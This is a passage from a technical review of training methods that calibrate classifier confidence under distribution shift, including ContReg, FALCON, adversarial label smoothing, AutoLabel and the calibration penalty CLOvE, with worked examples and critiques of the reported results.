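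A simpler explanation is that the network learned to recognise house numbers, and little else, as out-of-domain, as Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier did when trained with the same outliers. Replacing the uniform target with cosine similarity does not solve this problem, because it comes from the choice of outliers.

### The loss of accuracy

All three methods that trained with outliers lowered in-domain accuracy on every dataset:

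| In-domain data | Ordinary training | Cross-entropy and $\ell_1$ | ContReg | ContRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 90.66% | 90.76% | 89.01% |
| House numbers | 96.67% | 95.34% | 95.25% | 94.97% |
| Clothing | 95.27% | 93.89% | 93.68% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.44% | 62.30% | 72.78% | 64.32% |

ContReg almost doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10, from 4.94% to 9.24%, though Mitros calls the reduction in accuracy small. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a similar network with Outlier Exposure, its error rate on CIFAR-10 rose by only about 0.1 percentage points.

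Overlap between the datasets may explain part of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, since the CIFAR-100 outliers include animals and vehicles that resemble CIFAR-10 classes. It cannot be the main reason on CIFAR-100, where the outliers were house numbers that look nothing like the in-domain photographs and accuracy still fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. The weights of the added terms may have been too high. ContReg kept much more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than the control, which is its clearest advantage over a uniform target in these experiments.

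Adding Monte Carlo dropout to ContReg lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 further, to 64.04%, and AUROC on bedrooms from 0.714 to 0.642. Mitros and Mac Namee take results like these as a sign that too much regularisation can harm detection.

### Corruption error is not calibration error

The paper motivates its losses with the problem of overconfident predictions, but it reports no calibration error for them. It reports "mCE", or mean corruption error, which measures wrong predictions on distorted images. These images come from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the two test sets with 15 kinds of distortion, such as fog and snow, at five strengths. The thesis defines mCE as the sum of the errors over the five strengths, averaged over the kinds of distortion. This measure does not involve confidence, so a network can have a low mCE and still be badly calibrated.

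On CIFAR-10-C, ContReg had the lowest value at 120.0, compared with 161.1 for ordinary training and 120.9 for ordinary training with Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-100-C, the control had the lowest at 247.8, compared with 337.9 for ContReg, 536.6 for ordinary training with dropout and 717.0 for ordinary training. A sum of five error rates in per cent is at most 500, so at least the last two values must be wrong or measure something else. The apparent improvement on CIFAR-100-C is therefore not reliable.

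The detection results do not measure calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In another part of the thesis, Mitros compared calibration with the ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using networks trained without the new losses. For each dataset, he combined three architectures with ordinary training, Monte Carlo dropout or SWAG, which gave nine networks. Mitros trained each network on half of the classes and used the other half as unfamiliar inputs. The correlation between a network's ECE and the difference in entropy between the two halves was −0.06 on CIFAR-10, 0.36 on house numbers, −0.20 on clothing and −0.76 on CIFAR-100. Better separation clearly went with better calibration only on CIFAR-100, and nine networks are too few to say much about the weaker correlations.

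The effect of ContReg and ContRank on calibration is therefore unknown. For the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ContReg, good in-domain calibration would require an average confidence of about 0.91. On unrelated images, the average should be close to 0.10. Mitros and Mac Namee could have computed both averages from the predictions they used to calculate the AUROC.

### Altered training images as outliers

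Both losses need additional unlabelled data, which Mitros considers a drawback, especially in fields such as medicine where such data are scarce. Mitros proposes creating the outliers by altering the training images or adding adversarial noise to them, but does not test this in the thesis.

Under the proposal, ContReg with a negative $\lambda$ would push the network towards uniform predictions on altered images, and so would the $\ell_1$ term of ContRank. But an altered photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat, so it is a shifted example with a known class, and a uniform prediction on it would be underconfident whenever the network can still recognise the cat. Neither loss uses the altered image's label, which is available and could be used to check whether low confidence is justified.

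## Calibration error as a loss on adversarial examples

*Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration* (Tomani and Buettner, 2020) proposes FALCON, short for "fast adversarial calibration", for classifiers whose inputs drift away from the training data. In each round of training, FALCON changes the training images in a direction that raises the network's loss, uses their labels to measure how often the network is still right, and moves its confidence towards that accuracy. The added loss term is therefore a form of calibration error and, unlike uniform targets and cosine similarity, takes into account whether predictions are right.

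### The fast gradient sign method

FALCON makes its out-of-domain examples with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For an image $x$ with label $y$ and cross-entropy $\ell(x, y)$, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\bigl( \nabla_x \, \ell(x, y) \bigr).$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x \, \ell$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount $\epsilon$.

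Small changes add up because they all raise the loss. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels and every gradient entry has a magnitude of 0.01. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing one pixel raises the loss by about 0.001, and changing all of them raises it by about 0.78. If the signs were random, most of the effects would cancel and the loss would typically move by about 0.03. This calculation assumes the loss is linear over that distance, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that real networks are close enough to linear for the method to work. In its tests, a maxout classifier misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The method needs only one gradient per image, while the search in ACET takes 40 steps.

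Tomani and Buettner chose adversarial images because developers often do not know which shifts will affect a classifier. If each of $D$ pixels can move up or down, there are $2^D$ possible directions, too many to cover. They argue that a random direction is unlikely to represent real shifts, whereas an adversarial direction is chosen to make the loss high. They expect calibration in these directions to extend to rotated or blurred images, but only experiments can confirm this.

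*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found on three datasets that a network's predictions are more likely to be poorly calibrated and unstable on images where small adversarial changes fool it. The paper's method smooths the labels of training images according to how easily such changes fool the network, which improved calibration, particularly on shifted data.

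### One round of training

Each round of FALCON has six steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images and draw one value of $\epsilon$ at random from 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.45.
2. Make an adversarial version of every image in the batch with this $\epsilon$.
3. Update the weights on the original images, using the cross-entropy and an entropy term, $L_S$.
4. Classify the adversarial images and sort the predictions into ten confidence bins of equal width.
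5. Compute the accuracy in each bin from the original labels.
6. Update the weights on the adversarial images, using the calibration loss $L_{\text{adv}}$.

Choosing $\epsilon$ at random exposes the network to a wide range of distortions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.45 turns a mid-grey pixel almost black or almost white. One round in ten has $\epsilon = 0$, so its adversarial images are the unchanged training images.

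All images in a batch share the same $\epsilon$, so that a bin doesn't mix images distorted by different amounts. Otherwise, a bin could contain equal numbers of lightly distorted images with 90% accuracy and heavily distorted images with 50% accuracy. A confidence of 70% on all of them would match the bin's accuracy but be wrong for both groups.

### The calibration loss

For a batch of $n$ adversarial images, the loss is

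$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( \text{acc}(B_{m_i}) - \text{conf}(i) \bigr)^2},$$

where $\text{conf}(i)$ is the confidence of prediction $i$ and $\text{acc}(B_{m_i})$ is the accuracy of the bin that contains it. Tomani and Buettner derived it from the ECE by summing over predictions instead of bins and squaring the gaps.

Suppose the top bin contains four predictions and only one is right, so its accuracy is 0.25. The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to each confidence.

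| Confidence | Prediction | Gap | Squared gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.490 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.490 | 0.50 |
| 0.92 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.449 | 0.48 |
| 0.98 | right | 0.73 | 0.533 | 0.52 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.96, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the square root, 1.40. All four slopes are positive, so a training step lowers all four confidences. The correct prediction has the steepest slope because its confidence is furthest from 0.25.

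Lowering the confidence of a correct prediction makes sense if the network cannot distinguish the four images. It gives them almost the same confidence and is right on one in four, so the calibrated confidence is 25% for each. But the loss does not help the network distinguish the correct prediction from the others, because every prediction in a bin has the same target. If the four confidences fall together, the accuracy stays at 25%, and the loss keeps lowering them until they reach that value.

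The loss can also slightly penalise a calibrated network. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have 61% confidence and are right 61% of the time, and the other half have 69% confidence and are right 69% of the time. The ECE is zero, but $L_{\text{adv}}$ pulls all of them towards 65%.

The square root has a larger effect. The slope for prediction $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\, \text{conf}(i)} = \frac{\text{conf}(i) - \text{acc}(B_{m_i})}{L_{\text{adv}}},$$

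and the squares of these slopes always add up to one. If the four confidences were only 0.01 above the accuracy, the loss would be 0.02, but each slope would still be 0.50. The overall pull on the confidences therefore does not weaken as calibration improves. The loss also grows with the square root of the batch size when the gaps stay the same, so a weight chosen for one batch size may not suit another.

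### Accuracy as the target

A uniform target would be wrong for many adversarial images. If a ten-class network still classifies 90% of lightly distorted images correctly, a uniform target would push its confidence towards 10%, whereas $L_{\text{adv}}$ pushes it towards 90%. When distortion is so strong that accuracy falls to 10% or less, both losses favour uniform predictions, because confidence cannot fall below $1/K$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ can therefore handle both slightly shifted and unrecognisable images, without anyone having to decide how much distortion makes an image stop belonging to its class.

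Ordinary adversarial training, unlike FALCON, minimises the cross-entropy on adversarial images so that the network learns to classify them correctly. This often makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) reports an error on CIFAR-10 of 8.3% after normal training, 16.6% when half of the training images were adversarial and 19.4% when all of them were.

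Adversarial training can also worsen in-domain calibration. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with and without adversarial training, using an ECE whose bins each hold the same number of examples. On unaltered images, the error was 0.207 with adversarial training and 0.031 without it for CIFAR-10, and 0.090 with it and 0.037 without it for ImageNet. FALCON adjusts only the network's confidence on distorted images, rather than training it to give confident, correct answers.

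Accuracy on adversarial images has drawbacks as a target. The fast gradient sign method is designed to find especially harmful changes, so a network will usually make more mistakes on its images than on images with random changes of the same size. If the network represents the two kinds of image similarly, it may become underconfident on images with ordinary distortions.

The adversarial images also come from the training set, so in the rounds with $\epsilon = 0$ the target is the network's accuracy on its own training images. Like the control term in Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control, the loss can then preserve overconfidence caused by overfitting.

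### Gradients, bins and small batches

Accuracy has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the weights normally changes neither which predictions are right nor which bins they fall into. Emde and colleagues note that the binned ECE is neither convex nor differentiable. $L_{\text{adv}}$ can still train a network because each step treats the bin accuracies as constants, and the gradient passes only through the confidences. The gradient therefore omits the effect of predictions crossing into another bin.

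Suppose the top bin contains a wrong prediction with confidence 0.905 and three correct ones with confidences 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97. The bin's accuracy is 0.75 and the loss is 0.38, so training lowers all four confidences. If the wrong prediction's confidence drops to 0.895 and the others stay the same, the wrong prediction is alone in the bin below. That bin's accuracy is 0, and the top bin's accuracy becomes 1. The loss jumps to 0.90, and the next training step raises the confidences of the three correct predictions instead of lowering them. Kernel-based calibration penalties avoid such jumps because they do not use bins.

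Small batches make the bin accuracies noisy. If 50 images are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin contains five predictions. At a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy of such a bin has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for a bin of 100. A bin with one prediction always has a measured accuracy of 0 or 1. Much of this noise averages out over many batches, but because the slopes do not shrink near perfect calibration, even a well-calibrated network keeps receiving sizeable random corrections. A small weight on $L_{\text{adv}}$ makes these corrections smaller.

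The softmax shrinks the gradient of the loss where confidence is highest. The gradient with respect to the top logit equals the gradient with respect to the confidence $p$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.048 at 95% confidence and 0.0001 at 99.99%. A network that gives wrong answers with near-total confidence therefore changes very slowly.

$L_{\text{adv}}$ also cannot replace the cross-entropy. Like the ECE, it can be zero for a network that gives every class the same probability on every input. It does not reward raising the probability of the correct class, so the network can learn to classify only from the training steps on the original images.

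### The entropy term

The other added term, $L_S$, uses only the original images. For one image with label $y$, it is

$$L_S = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k \neq y} \log p_k.$$

This loss term is the cross-entropy with a uniform target, omitting the term for the correct class. Tomani and Buettner introduce it to encourage high entropy when the network is wrong, by spreading the probability on the incorrect classes evenly among them. They add that it does not directly affect the main loss.

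The formula, however, applies to every training image, including those the network classifies correctly. For ten classes, the term is 4.14 when the correct class has a probability of 91% and the others have 1% each. It falls to 2.07 for a uniform prediction. Its lowest value, 1.98, occurs when the correct class has zero probability and the other nine are equally likely, so on its own the term would train the network to rule out the correct class.

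The cross-entropy prevents this if the weight $\lambda_S$ is small enough. Together, the two losses are

$$-\log p_y - \frac{\lambda_S}{K} \sum_{k \neq y} \log p_k.$$

As with uniform targets, the best probabilities are proportional to the coefficients of the logarithms, which are 1 for the correct class and $\lambda_S / K$ for each of the others. The optimal probability of the correct class is therefore

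$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_S (K-1)/K}.$$

The optimum divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. Label smoothing has the same optimum, so $L_S$ is effectively label smoothing on the in-domain images. For ten classes, the optimum depends on $\lambda_S$ as follows.

| $\lambda_S$ | Probability of the correct class | Probability of each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.001 |
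| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.109 |

Tomani and Buettner report 50 as the best value of $\lambda_S$ for MNIST, a ten-class dataset of handwritten digits. With the published formulas, a network trained this way would assign the lowest probability to the correct digit. Yet accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.1% in a sensitivity test of $\lambda_S$ values from 10 to 100. The calibration loss cannot be the reason for this high accuracy, because it does not reward accuracy.

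The experiments must therefore have used another scale or another form of the term. An optimal probability of 99% would require a weight of about 0.011 in the formula, which is the reported value of 50 divided by about 4,500. Averaging one loss over a batch of 128 images while summing the other would reduce the weight only to 0.39, which still gives an optimal probability of 74%. Anyone who implements FALCON from the paper should choose $\lambda_S$ again instead of copying the reported value.

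### Calibration on distorted digits and photographs

Tomani and Buettner tested FALCON on MNIST with LeNet, a small image classifier, and on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, a larger one. They used nine kinds of distortion that were not part of training, each at ten strengths. The published figures label the distortions as left and right rotations, a shear, three shifts and three zooms. In the table, accuracy is for undistorted test images, and the ECE is the mean over the nine kinds of distortion.

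| Method | Accuracy, MNIST | ECE under shift, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE under shift, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with dropout | 99.0% | 0.243 | 87.2% | 0.329 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.2% | 0.179 | 86.5% | 0.163 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.0% | 0.242 | 86.8% | 0.178 |
| Variational inference | 98.9% | 0.184 | 86.7% | 0.147 |
| Mixup | 99.1% | 0.200 | 87.1% | 0.230 |
| Evidential deep learning | 98.9% | 0.102 | 87.0% | 0.137 |
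| FALCON | 99.1% | 0.082 | 86.6% | 0.127 |

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, here five. Variational inference learns a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities.

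Compared with ordinary training, FALCON lowered the ECE by 66% on MNIST and 61% on CIFAR-10, with only a small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was only 0.020 lower than that of evidential deep learning on MNIST and 0.010 lower on CIFAR-10. Since the averages have no error margins, the difference on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance.

Tomani and Buettner's ECE may hide some errors, because they computed a single value for each kind of distortion from the predictions at all ten strengths. Underconfidence on weakly distorted images can then cancel overconfidence on strongly distorted ones, as can also happen in a training bin that mixes strengths. For vertical zoom on MNIST, they also computed the ECE at each strength, and it stayed low at all ten only for FALCON and evidential deep learning.

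FALCON also lowered confidence on images the network could not be expected to classify. An MNIST classifier trained with FALCON was less confident on pictures of clothing than classifiers trained with any other method. On CIFAR-10 photographs at the highest distortion strength, FALCON was the only method in the main comparison with a median confidence below 50%. Its median was still far above the 10% appropriate for an unrecognisable image in a ten-class task.

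Tomani and Buettner also trained a classifier together with Lee and colleagues' generator, to illustrate that methods designed for detection do not give calibrated confidence under shift. They report that FALCON had a consistently lower ECE on CIFAR-10 than this classifier and their other additional baselines, which included Mixup and a method that recalibrates a trained network on in-domain data.

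### ImageNet and photographs from unusual angles

For ImageNet, Tomani and Buettner fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with FALCON at a very low learning rate. They compared it with the ensemble of ten networks from Ovadia and colleagues, the best-calibrated method in that earlier study. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, the mean ECE was 0.036 for the single FALCON network and 0.056 for the ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate (78.3% against 75.4%), but an ensemble of FALCON networks reached 78.2%.

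They also used ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs of everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. It has 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, every model's accuracy dropped by about 40%, and FALCON had a considerably lower ECE than the ensemble. The photographs from the other 200 classes served as unrelated examples, and FALCON's confidence on them was lower too.

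ObjectNet is important evidence because its images are real photographs, whereas most of the other tests use artificial distortions. Success on artificial distortions does not always carry over to real shifts. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that methods with aggressive image augmentation, such as AugMix, performed well on artificially corrupted images but poorly on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts.

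Tomani and Buettner estimate that FALCON needs five to ten times less energy than an ensemble, because an ensemble requires training five or ten networks. This assumes that training with FALCON takes as much energy as ordinary training. Making adversarial images and training on them can require up to two extra passes through the network for every ordinary one, so FALCON probably reduces training energy by a factor closer to two to five. Once trained, a FALCON network needs one pass per image, the same as an ordinary network.

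### Sequences and text

FALCON needs only gradients and predictions, so it also works with recurrent networks, which read their input one element at a time. Tomani and Buettner trained two common types, LSTM and GRU, on MNIST images presented as sequences of pixels. They also trained an LSTM on 20 Newsgroups, a set of articles in 20 categories. They distorted the articles by randomly swapping words.

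| Method | LSTM, digits: accuracy | LSTM, digits: ECE | GRU, digits: accuracy | GRU, digits: ECE | LSTM, news: accuracy | LSTM, news: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with dropout | 98.6% | 0.327 | 99.1% | 0.334 | 75.9% | 0.449 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.6% | 0.334 | 98.0% | 0.296 | 72.8% | 0.375 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.0% | 0.222 | 99.0% | 0.168 | 77.3% | 0.218 |
| FALCON | 97.8% | 0.118 | 98.8% | 0.108 | 75.7% | 0.158 |

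FALCON's advantage over the ensemble ranges from 0.060 to 0.104, much larger than its lead over evidential deep learning on images. Evidential deep learning was not competitive on these tasks, with an accuracy of 39% for the LSTM on digits and 49.3% on the news articles. FALCON was slightly less accurate than ordinary training in all three cases.

The result on text is encouraging because the training and test distortions are so different. The fast gradient sign method can only shift numbers, such as the vectors that represent words inside the network, so it cannot replace one word with another. Better-calibrated confidence after random word swaps suggests that the training also helps with distortions it doesn't use.

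On the most strongly distorted inputs, where accuracy was close to chance, FALCON's predictions had an average entropy of 1.71 and 1.61 for the digit sequences and 2.23 for the news articles. The maximum entropy is 2.30 for ten classes and 3.00 for 20. The predictions were much less certain than those of the other methods, but some way from uniform.

### How much each term contributes

Tomani and Buettner retrained the MNIST classifier with each added term alone. Each term improved calibration under shift compared with ordinary training, and using both gave consistently better results. Part of FALCON's improvement therefore comes from $L_S$, which uses no out-of-domain examples. It is unclear how standard label smoothing would compare if it were well tuned.

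The terms may complement each other because, with the softmax, $L_{\text{adv}}$ has little effect on the logits at extreme confidences. The slope of $L_S$ with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y (K-1)/K$, which is largest when the network is most confident in the correct class, so smoothing on the original images can keep confidence away from 100%.

FALCON's results depend moderately on the weights. For vertical zoom on MNIST, the ECE varied by less than 0.04 as the weight of $L_{\text{adv}}$ went from 0.0005 to 0.03, and by less than 0.06 as $\lambda_S$ went from 10 to 100. Tomani and Buettner call this robust, and the variation is small compared with the improvement over ordinary training. But it can be larger than FALCON's average lead of 0.020 over evidential deep learning on the same dataset, so FALCON could lose that lead with less careful tuning.

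### In-domain underconfidence and temperature scaling

FALCON left the MNIST classifier somewhat underconfident on ordinary test images, though less so than evidential deep learning did. Temperature scaling normally corrects this, but when Tomani and Buettner applied it to FALCON, the network became overconfident on inputs far from the training data.

For example, suppose a ten-class network has 90% confidence on in-domain images but classifies 99% of them correctly, while on heavily distorted images its confidence and accuracy are both 30%. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, a temperature of 0.65 raises the in-domain confidence to 99%, but it also raises the confidence on the distorted images to 47%, which makes the network overconfident on them by 17 percentage points.

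FALCON may therefore make a network somewhat underconfident on familiar inputs while improving its calibration on unfamiliar ones. As with Outlier Exposure, whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the inputs shift.

### Lower-confidence labels for adversarial images

Other methods keep the cross-entropy loss on adversarial images but lower the confidence of the labels, rather than adding a calibration loss. Unlike $L_{\text{adv}}$, this also trains the network to predict the correct class.

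Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method of Stutz and colleagues, mixes the correct label with the uniform distribution according to the size of the change $\delta$. The share of the correct label is

$$\left( 1 - \min\left( 1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon} \right) \right)^{\rho},$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Stutz and colleagues use $\rho = 10$, so the share falls very quickly. When the change is a tenth of the maximum, the share is 35%, and the target for the correct class in a ten-class task is 41%. At half the maximum, the target is almost exactly uniform.

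The formula does not depend on whether the network still classifies the image correctly. If the network is right on 95% of images with the smaller change, a confidence target of 41% makes it severely underconfident on them. Low confidence suits the method's purpose, which is to reject attacks. Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of the correctly classified clean images, then measure the errors among the images that pass.

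On images of house numbers, they tested the networks against attacks not used in training, which limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. The error was 29.0% with their method and 99.4% with ordinary adversarial training on half of each batch. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their method's error was 8.5%, compared with 12.3% after normal training. Low confidence therefore extends to distortions not seen in training, but these results measure rejection rather than calibration.

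*What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets the labels from measured calibration. After each epoch, its method, AutoLabel, compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on a held-out set distorted in the same way as the training images. If the network is overconfident, AutoLabel lowers the probability of the correct class in the training labels by the ECE multiplied by a step size, and if the network is underconfident, it raises the probability by that amount. For an overconfident network with an ECE of 0.2 and a step size of 0.5, a label of 100% drops to 90%. AutoLabel does not let the label fall below the measured accuracy.

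Like FALCON, AutoLabel aims to match confidence to accuracy, but it avoids two of FALCON's problems by measuring accuracy on images held out from training and by using all of them instead of one small batch. However, it needs extra labelled data and a separate label for each type or strength of distortion. On CIFAR-100, Qin and colleagues trained with five image transformations and tested on 17 other corruptions. AutoLabel gave higher accuracy and a lower ECE than ordinary labels on both clean and corrupted images, and the advantage grew with the strength of the training distortions. When they applied it to adversarial training, it reduced the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack.

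### Ambiguous images between two classes

In *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019) make realistic images that resemble more than one class, whereas adversarial changes to pixels usually look like noise. They train an encoder, a decoder and a classifier that takes the encoder's codes as input. Starting from the code of a training image, they move in small steps towards another class and decode points along the way, so a 0 may gradually turn into a 1. They label each decoded image with the classifier's output, so an image halfway between two classes has a label divided between them.

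Patel and colleagues also tried replacing these soft labels with hard ones, which give all the probability to the most likely class, and with uniform ones. The table shows in-domain results for CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, an image classifier. The calibration error is the ECE with the same number of examples in each bin, and the AUROC is for detecting house numbers.

| Labels for the generated images | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUROC |
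|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 0.032 | 92.8% | 0.908 |
| Soft | 0.014 | 94.5% | 0.925 |
| Hard | 0.006 | 93.7% | 0.891 |
| Uniform | 0.026 | 93.9% | 0.968 |

Uniform labels were the best of the three for detection but the worst for calibration, and the calibration ranking was the same with a Wide Residual Network. This supports using labels that reflect the content of an image, at least when the image still resembles the known classes. The error with hard labels was surprisingly low, which suggests that the generated images matter more for calibration than the softness of their labels.

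These gains are for familiar inputs, where temperature scaling also works well. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling an ordinary network usually gave a lower calibration error than training with the generated images alone, and using both methods together gave the lowest error. On CIFAR-100, training with the generated images did at least as well as temperature scaling. Patel and colleagues left corrupted images for future work, so their results cannot be compared directly with FALCON's.

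### Attacks on calibration itself

The fast gradient sign method raises the cross-entropy, which is not the same as maximising the calibration error. Emde and colleagues designed attacks that change a network's confidence without changing its predicted classes, and therefore its accuracy. The most effective attack lowers the probability of the correct class as far as possible, which makes correct predictions less confident and can make wrong ones more confident. With changes of at most 2/255 of the pixel range, it raised the calibration error of an ImageNet classifier from 0.037 to 0.472.

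Someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice such an attack. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the damage, but another attack still raised the adversarially trained network's error from 0.090 to 0.135. FALCON's tests include no attacks of this kind. The perturbations in its training images vary in strength, but each is a single step that raises the cross-entropy. Its good calibration on rotations and corruptions therefore does not imply that it would withstand a deliberate search for miscalibrated predictions.

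Emde and colleagues propose training on the attacks. To find changes that raise the ECE, they optimise both the confidences and the assignment of predictions to bins. This handles the jumps between bins that the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ ignores, but requires a much more elaborate search than one gradient step. They report that this training can improve the guaranteed limits on calibration error under attack.

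## Calibration penalties across several labelled domains

FALCON has to create its own shifted images, but some developers already have real, labelled ones because their data come from several places, such as tissue scans from different hospitals. They can measure the calibration error on each hospital's scans separately and penalise it during training.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, argue that such a penalty also makes a classifier more accurate in new domains. In their example, a classifier gives some patients a 90% probability of being ill, but 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the classifier is calibrated at this score on the pooled data, so a penalty computed on that data would not correct the score. The difference between the hospitals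 suggests that the score relies on a feature whose link to illness varies between them, such as technicians' marks on X-rays.

### Features whose relation to the label changes

Wald and colleagues call a feature spurious if its relation to the label changes between domains. Their example uses coloured digits, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In one version, the digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in every domain. Its colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Two simple classifiers, trained on equal numbers of images from both training domains, would behave as follows.

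| Classifier | Confidence | Accuracy, training domain A | Accuracy, training domain B | Accuracy, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 85% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Uses only shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both classifiers are calibrated on the pooled training data, and ordinary training favours colour because it is right more often. The colour classifier's miscalibration is visible only when each domain is measured separately. It is underconfident by 5 percentage points in domain A and overconfident by 5 in domain B. In the test domain it is overconfident by 75.

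### A calibration penalty without bins

To penalise these gaps, Wald and colleagues use the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed in 2018. For $m$ predictions from one domain with confidences $\hat{p}_i$, it is

$$\text{MMCE} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} (c_i - \hat{p}_i)(c_j - \hat{p}_j)\, k(\hat{p}_i, \hat{p}_j), \qquad k(\hat{p}_i, \hat{p}_j) = e^{-2.5\,(\hat{p}_i - \hat{p}_j)^2},$$

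where $c_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference $c_i - \hat{p}_i$ is −0.9 for a wrong prediction with 90% confidence and 0.1 for a right one. Two wrong predictions with confidences of 90% and 80% add 0.70 to the sum, while a right one at 90% and a wrong one at 80% add −0.08. For a calibrated classifier, the contributions from different predictions cancel on average.

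The function $k$, called a kernel, gives less weight to pairs whose confidences are further apart. It is 1 for equal confidences, 0.98 for confidences 0.1 apart and 0.54 for confidences 0.5 apart. The MMCE has no bins, so it avoids the jumps of $L_{\text{adv}}$. Its gradient also shrinks as calibration improves, because the formula has no square root.

This kernel is wide, so opposite errors partly cancel. Suppose half of the predictions have 55% confidence and 65% accuracy, and the other half have 95% confidence and 85% accuracy. The ECE is 0.10 and the MMCE is 0.0016. If both halves were overconfident by 10 points, the ECE would be the same but the MMCE would be 0.0084. Sampling noise raises the MMCE in small batches, because the sum pairs each prediction with itself and these terms are never negative. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected MMCE of 0.0033 on 64 predictions at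 70% confidence. In a very large sample, a gap of almost 6 points between confidence and accuracy would produce the same value.

The calibration loss over environments (CLOvE) is the sum of the MMCE over the training domains $e$. Training minimises it together with the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{e} \Bigl[ \text{cross-entropy}_e + \lambda \, \text{MMCE}_e \Bigr]$$

The colour classifier gives every image the same confidence, so its MMCE is the square of the average gap. This is 0.0025 in each training domain but zero on the pooled data. Like $L_{\text{adv}}$, the penalty cannot replace the cross-entropy.

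CLOvE needs labelled examples and a record of which domain each one came from. Unrelated outliers cannot replace these examples because every prediction on an outlier is wrong. With $c_i$ always 0, the penalty would only lower confidence, much as a uniform target does.

### When calibration rules out spurious features

In a simple setting, Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training domain gives no weight to spurious features and therefore stays calibrated in every new domain. The proof makes these assumptions:

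- The classifier is linear, and the features have Gaussian distributions within each class.
- Only the means and covariances of the spurious features differ between domains. The class frequencies and the other features' distributions within each class stay the same.
- There are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains are varied enough. Almost any choice of domains meets this second condition.
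- Calibration is exact, which would take unlimited data to verify.

Suppose the two classes are equally common and, in domain $i$, the classifier's weighted sum of features, $z$, has mean $m_i$ for the first class, mean $-m_i$ for the second, and variance $s_i^2$ for both. The true log-odds of the first class are then $2 m_i z / s_i^2$. A classifier calibrated in every domain must predict these log-odds correctly in each one, so $m_i / s_i^2$ must be the same in all domains. Each additional domain adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. With enough domains, the only solutions give the spurious features zero weight.

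Two domains may not be enough even for one spurious feature. For example, a classifier might give weight 1 to a stable feature with mean ±1 and variance 1, and weight 0.5 to an independent spurious feature.

| Domain | Spurious mean | Spurious variance | $m_i$ | $s_i^2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | ±1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Training B | ±1.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.50 | 1.2 |
| New | ∓1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.4 |

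This classifier can use the spurious feature and still be perfectly calibrated in both training domains. In the new domain, the true log-odds are a third of the log-odds it predicts, so its predictions at 95% confidence are right 73% of the time. Adding the new domain to the training data would reveal the error.
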